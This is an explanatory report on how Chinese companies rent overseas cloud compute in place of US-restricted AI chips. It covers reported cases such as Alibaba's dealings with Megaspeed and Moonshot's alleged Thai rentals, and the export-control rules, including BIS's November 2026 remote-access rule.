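# Renting overseas cloud compute in place of restricted AI chips

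## What it means to rent a chip one may not buy

Renting cloud compute means paying to use someone else's computers over a network, while the machines stay where they are. Most AI developers do it, for reasons unrelated to export law. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that the computation used to train leading models had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, and that few developers could sensibly build and run their own data centers.

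Renting overseas compute became a matter of foreign policy because of a gap in US export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted shipments of the most advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. But according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules generally did not stop anyone in those countries from using the chips remotely. A company in Shanghai could lawfully use thousands of Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia, even though it could not lawfully receive them at home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence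 since 19 November 2026 to provide chips to a data center that gives "significant" compute to companies that could not lawfully receive the chips themselves.

### Accelerators, clusters and export controls

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are examples. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors and storage, and a cluster is a set of servers linked by a network fast enough for them all to work on one job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the clusters used for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, at thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators.

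Companies use these machines for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, by passing data through the model and repeatedly adjusting them. Inference runs the finished model for its users. A frontier training run occupies a large cluster for weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that can be used to resume training, on other machines if necessary.

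Export controls are a government's rules about which goods may leave its territory and who may receive them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), the US first imposed AI chip controls on its adversaries in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years. The rules still apply to American goods once they are abroad, so BIS can regulate an American chip in Malaysia as well as one in a Californian warehouse. For AI chips, much depends on whether a company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

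The gap comes from the definition of "export", which, as Latham & Watkins point out, dates from a time when hardware was physically shipped and users kept equipment on their own premises. A user in Shanghai can now run a program on a chip in a Malaysian data center without the chip leaving Malaysia.

### From the chip maker to the end user

A rental can involve seven parties, though one company often fills several of the roles. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker sells 4,000 accelerators to an investment fund that wants the rental income. The fund, now the chip owner, places the chips with a data center operator, which supplies the building, electricity and cooling under an arrangement called colocation. A provider runs the cluster by installing the management software, assigning machines to jobs and measuring usage for billing. A reseller buys a block of the provider's capacity and sells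 it in smaller pieces. The customer signs the reseller's contract, and the end user, perhaps the customer's sister company in another country, supplies the code and data. In a simpler rental, a large company such as Microsoft may be chip owner, operator and provider at once and sell directly to a developer that does its own training, which leaves only three parties.

In the long version, the fund owns the hardware throughout. The end user owns the data and the half-trained model, which sit on disks in the operator's building. Who else can read them depends on the form of service and on encryption. The trained model is a file of weights that the end user can copy out. Egan and Heim stress that a government cannot retract an exported chip but can have a rental stopped at any stage. Stopping the rental ends the end user's access to the chips, but it does not recover a model that has already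 been copied out.

Each company in the chain also knows only part of what is happening. The operator can read the electricity meter but may never learn the customer's name. The reseller has a name on a contract but cannot see the machines. The provider has detailed measurements, but for an account that belongs to the reseller. Claims about what "the provider" knows are most reliable when the chain is short.

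### Four forms of service

The customer may run almost none of the rented machine itself, or nearly all of it.

With a managed service, the customer hands over data and training code, or just data and a choice of settings. The provider's platform picks the machines, starts the job and restarts it when something breaks. Lawmakers can easily overlook managed services. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief on a bill to control remote access, faults the Senate's text for covering only "infrastructure as a service", the category for renting raw computing capacity. A company could train the same model on a managed platform, which that text would not cover.

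A virtual machine is a computer made of software. The provider runs software called a hypervisor on each physical server, which gives the customer what looks like a separate server with its own operating system. Heim and colleagues explain that the hypervisor is there partly to share out the hardware and partly to isolate the provider from the customer.

Large AI jobs tend to have servers to themselves, and a customer can rent whole physical servers without the hypervisor, an arrangement known as bare metal. The customer is then responsible for all the software, but the provider still controls the network.

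In the largest form of rental, one customer leases an entire facility with every accelerator in it, and the provider may handle only power, cooling and repairs. Terms in this market can be long. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes Chinese customers who have reserved Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years.

As the customer controls more of the machine, the provider sees less of the work by default. Heim and colleagues rate some measurements of chip activity as difficult to collect on bare metal. They also worry about developers that own their data centers, because developer and provider are then one company and may collude against a regulator. A provider with a single customer is a separate company, but it seems to have much the same reason not to question how the customer uses the chips.

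### Smuggling, ownership abroad and access to models

A trader who buys 500 accelerators, declares them for a university in one country and ships them without a licence to a laboratory in China is smuggling. Moving the hardware breaks the law, and the laboratory ends up with chips that no provider can switch off. A laboratory that rents chips can use them only until the rental ends.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a US licence to buy restricted chips, even if the chips stay outside China as they do with renting. If a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore orders 1,000 accelerators for its own data hall in Malaysia, for example, the order needs a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports BIS guidance that the requirement covers every destination outside the United States if the buyer's ultimate parent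 has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Until November 2026, the requirement generally did not cover the arrangement if the subsidiary instead paid a Malaysian provider for time on 1,000 accelerators that the provider owned, even if the chips, the building and the work were identical.

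A company in Hangzhou that pays an American developer to have a finished model answer its staff's questions is also using remote accelerators. But it doesn't choose the code or the training data, and it never holds the weights. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider. US officials have also used different powers to regulate them. IAPS describes a Commerce Department letter, based on rules about military-intelligence users, that required the developer Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covered remote use at all, though Anthropic did shut off access. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, which is partly model access and partly a managed service.

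### Hidden from whom

Tan wrote in May 2026 that the Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia were legal and not clandestine. A company that rents under its own name and trains what it said it would train is hiding nothing. Anyone who calls a program covert has to say whom it is hidden from, and there are four possibilities.

The cloud provider is the party closest to the customer, who might hide from it who the end user is or what the machines are doing. Hiding one does not hide the other. The customer may also not need to hide anything from the provider. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes sting operations against chip owners willing to rent to secret projects, which makes sense only if some owners would do so knowingly.

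The state that hosts the data center can send police or inspectors into the building, but it may not want to. Tan expects host governments to object to US-imposed customer checks because they would lose revenue and relationships.

The chips' home government, in practice the United States, has a stronger motive to collect intelligence on rentals but has to do so at a distance when the data centers are abroad. Tan suspects this is the most likely reason Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries to those in the United States, where the US government can collect intelligence more easily, but concedes that information about rentals inside the country is scarce.

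An international verifier would be an inspectorate under a treaty that limits frontier AI. No such treaty is in force, but the researchers who design them have thought hardest about secrecy. Scher's list of possible violators begins with states whose projects may be unknown to inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Inspectors must account for the use of known data centers and establish that nobody has hidden ones. A rented cluster will usually fall under the first task because it has an address, an owner and a billing system, even though the job it runs is secret.

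Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the ways of breaking a treaty into escape from monitored facilities, uncontrolled acquisition of chips and the use of hidden capacity. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, enforcement would fail first against hidden capacity. If so, a program that could do either would do better to own a small hidden cluster than to rent a visible one. But this assumes that inspectors watch visible clusters closely, and rentals have had little attention so far. Of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, two include customer checks by providers and one restricts cloud access for countries outside the treaty.

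Here, a covert frontier program is an effort to train a model near the state of the art while hiding it from a government or verifier that would act against it. The cloud provider may know about the program, and it matters because it could report what it has seen or cut off the program's computing power.

### The argument against renting

Anyone trying to keep a program secret has reason to avoid rented chips, because a provider can see how much compute each customer uses, check who the customer is and shut off access at any stage. Heim and Egan (2023) described these features for a different purpose. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, they compared exported chips with rented ones as things to regulate. They wrote that once a chip has left the country, officials have no control over what it does and little over who ends up with it.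 They concluded that the United States should supervise rentals rather than ban them outright.

Much of their comparison concerns what providers could do under suitable rules. They rate control over end users and end uses as "possible", and the customer checks they describe were a proposal. The argument needs more than that, because a power that nobody uses exposes no one. It also takes for granted that a program could rent enough accelerators for a frontier model in the first place; if it could not, renting would be unsuitable whatever providers saw or did. In its bare form the argument runs:

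1. A provider can see enough of a customer's work to recognise a frontier training run.
2. A provider has a duty to find out who its customer is, who owns it and what it wants the capacity for.
3. The provider, its suppliers or a government can take the capacity away before the training run ends.
4. A covert frontier program cannot afford recognition, identification or the loss of its chips in the middle of training.

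Conclusion: rented overseas capacity is unsuitable for a covert frontier program.

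## What restricted companies have rented

Since at least March 2023, five months after the first US controls, Chinese companies have rented chips they could not buy. The known deals range from a few hundred servers to contracts worth billions of dollars. Nearly all appear to have been lawful because the controls leave a gap for remote use. The companies still rarely announced them, and most of what follows comes from reporters and their unnamed sources.

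### The first rentals, 2023 and 2024

The earliest named renter is iFlytek, a state-backed voice-recognition company that the US government blacklisted in 2019. Two employees told the Financial Times that iFlytek was renting Nvidia A100s, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. In ForkLog's *Media* account, employees called renting expensive but workable and thought long-term use of a chip amounted to owning it.

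The chips iFlytek rented may not have been overseas, since Chinese providers also rented out A100s. Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services* mentions AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai company that charged $10 an hour for eight of them, or $1.25 per chip. The case is therefore good evidence that a blacklisted company could manage with rented chips, but it tells us little about renting abroad.

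The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering to rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China to Chinese companies, including start-ups. Smaller providers based in the United States, Europe and Asia sold similar services. The Google and Microsoft offers don't show that any Chinese company signed a contract, but they suggest that even a start-up could approach a major American cloud company about renting restricted chips.

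Oracle signed a deal with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which Firstpost covered in June 2024 in *TikTok mocks US sanctions, reportedly using loopholes to use NVIDIA's AI chips* (2024). Two people with knowledge of the arrangement told The Information that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States, which the rules allowed. China Telecom, a large state-owned carrier, sought a similar deal with other providers. Alibaba and Tencent talked to Nvidia about getting chips for American data centers that they would run themselves.

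According to Engadget, two small American cloud companies refused to rent H100 servers to ByteDance and China Telecom because the deals seemed to violate the spirit of the restrictions. They could refuse on those grounds only because they knew who the customers were. ByteDance's choice of Oracle fits poorly with Tan's suspicion that Chinese companies avoid American data centers because US intelligence can reach them more easily.

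Tan counts at least eleven Chinese state-linked entities that also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. The count doesn't show how many succeeded or how much computing was involved.

### Hard drives to Malaysia

In June 2025, as Asia Times recounts, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it. If each server held the usual eight AI chips, they rented about 2,400 chips. The Journal found no apparent breach of any law.

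The chips in this rental stayed in Malaysia, and the data and people traveled there. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center developer GDS, told Asia Times that companies in China can't import the chips but can export their data, train a model abroad and import the model. He has an interest in the trade because GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

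### Blackwell chips and larger contracts

By late 2025 Chinese companies were renting Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and the later B300. According to Tan, the Wall Street Journal reported in November that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up training AI systems for finance and science, was using around 2,300 of them through an Indonesian data center. The following month Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 per chip, but the hourly rate is hard to work out without knowing the length of the contract. Tan treats both deals as legal under the rules of the time.

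ByteDance planned to spend even more, $7 billion, on renting chips outside mainland China, according to Verdict, which cited The Information. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, was reportedly negotiating with data center operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East for Blackwell chips that had not yet arrived. In *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, Zuhair later described access to B200s through a Malaysian cloud provider. Neither account establishes how much of the $7 billion ByteDance spent, or whether the Malaysian deal came out of that budget.

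In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading language models, Qwen and Doubao, partly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The leases were lawful at the time. Operators in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April, when the US tightened its embargo on the weaker chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

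According to the same account, companies train the base model abroad, then copy the weights to China and run the model for users there, increasingly on chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Private data cannot leave China, so any further training on Chinese users' data has to happen there. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was an exception. It had stockpiled Nvidia hardware before the ban and continued training inside the country.

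### Alibaba and Megaspeed

Reporters have looked most closely at Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* reports, citing three people with direct knowledge, that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang in 2022, months before the first controls took effect. Huang later ran Megaspeed. The introduction was meant to help Alibaba gain access to hardware in Southeast Asia, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before US chip curbs*. One source said that Nvidia had introduced Alibaba to other companies for the same purpose.

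Two people explained the business model to the New York Times, whose findings Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, summarises:

1. Alibaba promised to be a customer.
2. Megaspeed used the promise to raise money and bought Nvidia chips with it.
3. Megaspeed placed the chips in data centers that other companies ran.
4. Alibaba and Alibaba's own customers used the chips remotely.

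Five people told the newspaper that this happened at a site in Johor, Malaysia, which the conglomerate YTL had built. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran the chips there.

The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* recounts Bloomberg's reporting that Alibaba distanced itself from the arrangement by routing it through a Singapore shell company. According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, Alibaba ultimately owned the Cayman Islands entity that controlled the shell. The shell is probably Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identifies as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and a customer of Megaspeed. A supplier tracing this chain would find Speedmatrix, then Megaspeed, then Apex, then Alibaba, and possibly one of Alibaba's cloud customers after that.

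#### What Megaspeed's records contain

On 1 December 2026, Reuters published the most detailed evidence so far, drawn from 110 internal contract approvals that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts their total at about US$13.3 billion (the title uses Singapore dollars). This total is a poor measure of the size of the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals.

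The entries for Apex are more useful. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) itemises them:

- refundable deposits, recorded in March 2025, of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement that runs to March 2028
- a $445 million agreement for 2,248 modules
- an Indonesian project of about $340 million for 625 systems
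- a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by the end of February 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second)
- monthly service agreements of around $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024

Some of these can be matched with Megaspeed's purchases. Speedmatrix recorded a $547 million order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Apex's $445 million agreement covers the same number of servers, so Speedmatrix probably meant them for Alibaba. At eight chips per server, they would hold almost 18,000 H200s.

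Both deposits are also remarkably large, at about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an order from Aivres for 249 modules with GB300s, a Blackwell product, at $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the systems are comparable, Apex's deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware. This fits with an account from a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies and taken some of their assets as a pledge. The person said such prepayments were common between data center firms and their customers. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that the Financial Times found Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business to Apex. Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit, roughly $2.2 billion, at the end of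 2024.

Unlike someone renting by the hour, Alibaba paid for the machines up front and had a claim on them if their owner failed, so it looks like both a renter and a lender here. It still did not own the chips, and ownership was what mattered under the export rules.

Reuters could not establish from the records who used the computing power, whether Chinese companies used it remotely, which deals went ahead, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some deals may have needed. The records also contain no evidence that hardware reached China. The account of Alibaba using chips in Johor is based on what people told the New York Times.

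The New York Times reported that Alibaba had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, whose researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. The newspaper could not determine whether any of Megaspeed's chips had gone from Alibaba to the lab. Alibaba called the report groundless and denied doing military work.

#### Smuggling allegations and replies

Megaspeed also faces an accusation that some of its chips went to China. Two of the New York Times's sources said that smugglers sometimes took chips meant for data centers like the one in Johor. That would be illegal even if the rentals are legal. In 2024, US authorities opened an investigation into possible export violations, and Singapore has been looking into possible false declarations in server purchases since February 2025. As of late November 2026, neither country had found Megaspeed in breach of US export rules.

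Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its operations comply with all applicable laws. But The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company has also said it is investigating whether it complied with the chip controls. US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called Apex's listing an error, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision. A listing based on risk does not establish that anyone diverted a chip, or that Alibaba's rentals broke the rules in force at the time.

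### Moonshot

Reports about Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, mix several kinds of access to chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reports the post and adds that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

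Kratsios made two claims, one about buying GB300 servers without a licence and one about renting time on GB300s in Thailand. Only the purchase would clearly have broken US rules, because such renting was generally lawful in July 2026. Ferreira (2026) distinguishes purchased systems from rented time on foreign clouds in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Kratsios did not name a provider in Thailand or give a number of chips. According to The Next Web, he had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, which would have to enforce the rules.

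Moonshot has sought capacity in Europe, but no signed lease has been reported. In early November 2026 CNBC reported that the company was in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips. Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference but also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, notes that US law did not restrict such sales at the time. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.)

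Moonshot had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. It dropped the deal the week Washington announced its November rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

The last Moonshot rental was inside China. Financing documents seen by Bloomberg describe an August 2026 contract for 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) gives the price as 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought the servers from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and it used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

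Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Nvidia and the server maker, Super Micro, said they do no business with the firms involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence for the servers.

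If the contract is genuine, its price helps explain the appeal of renting abroad. Bloomberg estimated that the price, about $2 million per server, was roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States.

### How the rentals came to light

The table lists the main overseas cases. A dash means that the sources above give no price.

| Renter | Chips | Place and intermediaries | Price | Legal status at the time | How it became public |
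|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Nvidia's best, number unknown | United States; Oracle | – | Lawful | Two people told The Information |
| Engineers from Beijing, 2025 | About 300 servers | Malaysian data center | – | No apparent breach | Wall Street Journal |
| INF Tech, 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwells | Indonesian data center | – | Lawful | Wall Street Journal |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, 2025 | High-end Nvidia chips, number unknown | Singapore and Malaysia; non-Chinese operators | – | Lawful | Financial Times |
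| Tencent, 2025 | 15,000 B200s | Japanese cloud provider | $1.2 billion | Lawful | Described by Tan |
| Alibaba, by late 2024 | H200 and Blackwell systems, deliveries unconfirmed | Southeast Asia; Singapore shell, Megaspeed, Speedmatrix | About $4.2 billion prepaid to Megaspeed and others | Renting generally lawful; smuggling allegations under investigation | Unnamed sources, company filings, leaked records |
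| Moonshot, 2026 (alleged) | GB300s, number unknown | Thailand; unnamed party | – | Renting generally lawful; the alleged purchase was not | White House official's post |
| Moonshot, 2026 (dropped) | Blackwells, number unknown | Indonesian data center | $150 million | Dropped when the rule changed | Two people told The Information |

The table's rows may overlap, so their total isn't a reliable estimate of the market's size. For instance, some of the capacity Alibaba used for Qwen in Malaysia could well have been Megaspeed's.

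The Next Web notes that the buyers of the chips rarely name their Chinese clients, and that the clients avoid open ties to the buyers even though the rules permit the arrangement. The clients may have expected the rules to change, or wanted to spare their suppliers trouble in Washington. Some may also have been concerned about Beijing's reaction, since it has pressed technology companies to consider Chinese chips first. Alibaba apparently used a shell company when it had no legal need to, so the use of one is poor evidence that a rental is illegal.

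People with inside knowledge revealed most of these deals. Much of the rest came to light through documents, especially where the deals involved heavy borrowing. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced the money through the two companies' subsidiaries and drew on Megaspeed's 2024 financial statements. The pledge over Speedmatrix's assets appears in corporate filings, and the Qingyang contract became public because somebody had borrowed against it. None of the reports credits a provider with reporting its customer, although some of the unnamed sources may have worked for providers.

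The public often learned of these arrangements later than Nvidia or US officials did. Nvidia knew about Alibaba's plans in 2022, if The Information's sources are right. US officials were investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited its office in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The New York Times reported on the investigation that October, about a year after Apex's monthly service agreements. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Speedmatrix recorded its $804 million order for GB300 modules through Aivres. Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered them, and Nvidia has since said that it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

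So the US government may have known about rentals that were not public. But officials don't seem to have had complete information. In the summer of 2026, the enforcement arm of BIS began a review to list the countries where Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely, which suggests it didn't already have such a list.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. They mostly involve famous companies, very large sums or models good enough to make people ask which chips had trained them. A frontier-sized rental would probably share some of those features, and more lenders, landlords and employees would know about a larger deal, but this is a guess based on the deals that became public. A smaller rental with few insiders and no borrowing would leave much less for reporters to find, and we can't tell from the known cases how many of those there have been.

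## When US law requires a licence for remote access

Chinese companies could rent chips they could not lawfully buy because of a position that BIS took in January 2009, long before it restricted any AI chip. In an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to its Export Administration Regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

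The regulations cover goods, software and technology, which here means technical information. BIS's view is that a foreign engineer who sends a job to an American supercomputer has bought a service, and that the machine has not been exported. BIS treated hosted software the same way. According to Wiley, a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

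This position became much more important in 2022, when BIS began restricting chips that are valuable only for the calculations they perform, because a customer can get most of that value by running the calculations remotely. Some uses still required a licence. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that suppliers might need one to send chips to a cloud provider if they knew that a Chinese company would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover training a commercial chatbot.

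### Licences based on headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first dealt with purchases by foreign subsidiaries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a licence requirement based on where a buyer is headquartered. The requirement took effect on 17 November 2023 and did not cover renting. BIS asked for comments on the rule, and Heim and Egan submitted a comparison of exported and rented chips.

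In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by tier of country. It also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. That control could have mattered for rentals, because a renter copies the weights home when training ends. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

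The announcement left some exporters understandably unsure whether the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement out of its own section of the regulations and into the new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had now stopped enforcing.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the older requirement still applied. BIS added that "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". A Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia that had acquired its chips during the confusion could therefore apparently keep running them.

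BIS could already influence remote use through conditions on chip licences. In January 2026 it set out a policy for licensing some chips to China itself. The terms, published in the Federal Register, require the company receiving the chips to screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. But such a condition applies only if the chips need a licence, and a Malaysian provider buying for its own data center often did not need one.

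### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. Export law covers exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. According to Latham & Watkins, the Act would also let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items covered by its rules. The firm says BIS has spent some 15 years trying to clarify how its controls apply to cloud computing.

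The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill was still before the Senate when IAPS published its brief.

The Act would not itself forbid any rental, because BIS would still have to write rules under the new power. Those rules could be simpler than the current ones, because BIS could require a licence for the access itself, regardless of when the chips arrived at the data center. It might also be able to do this for data centers inside the United States, since the regulations cover chips there too.

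### The rule of November 2026

Without waiting for the bill, BIS put an interim final rule on public display on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. An interim final rule is binding from the start, and the public can comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

The main change is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips that it knows are going to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies covered by the 2023 headquarters requirement. The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers indirect access, so putting a reseller between the provider and the Chinese company should make no difference.

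The licence is for supplying the chips, so a Chinese company that uses them remotely through a Thai data center does not apply for one. If Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which sells to the data center, each of them has to consider who will use the data center's computing power.

#### What a supplier has to know

In the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask who the data center's customers are, and BIS expects suppliers to look into who owns those customers.

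The test applies at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster. A supplier that ships chips with no reason to expect Chinese customers does not break § 744.24 if the data center signs a Chinese customer a year later. The obligation then falls on whoever has the chips.

A supplier also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. Foreign goods with only a small share of American content normally fall outside US export rules under the *de minimis* provisions. According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24 overrides these provisions, so a covered American chip is still subject to the rule after a foreign company has put it in a server.

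BIS will review applications case by case, so it could, for example, approve a Chinese company's rental for drug discovery and refuse one for training a frontier model. The rule is too new for a pattern of decisions to have emerged.

#### One customer or all of them?

A provider with several Chinese customers needs to know whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's explanation of the rule does not settle this. In one place it describes computing power supplied "to or for an entity" with a covered headquarters, which suggests a separate count for each customer, but elsewhere it refers to data centers supplying "companies". Among the law firms, Wiley uses the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural.

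The threshold seems more likely to count all customers together. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to access at a data center or across "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance work and copy data between them so as to function as one, even if they are connected only digitally. If BIS adds up access across separate buildings, it would be odd for it not to add up access by separate customers in the same building.

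There is also a decent argument for counting each customer's chips separately. BIS wants to restrict computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models, and two unrelated companies with 400 chips each will not ordinarily combine them to train one. A cautious provider would still count all customers together until BIS says otherwise. Morrison Foerster says the industry should comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

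The wording applies to chips going to a data center that serves covered customers above the threshold, and does not obviously require that those customers use the new chips. A shipment meant entirely for a Malaysian bank could therefore need a licence because a Chinese company uses other chips in the same data center. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, which makes sense if this is a real risk.

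#### Existing chips and existing customers

Section 744.24 can apply to chips that are already installed. Under US export rules, a "transfer" within a foreign country includes a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item doesn't move. If a data center starts providing covered companies with computing power above the threshold, the chips have a new end use. The owner, operator or other party making the change then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

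Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the end of this period. It also gives 21 December 2026 as the last day for completing shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect, which are allowed only under certain conditions.

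#### Recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems.

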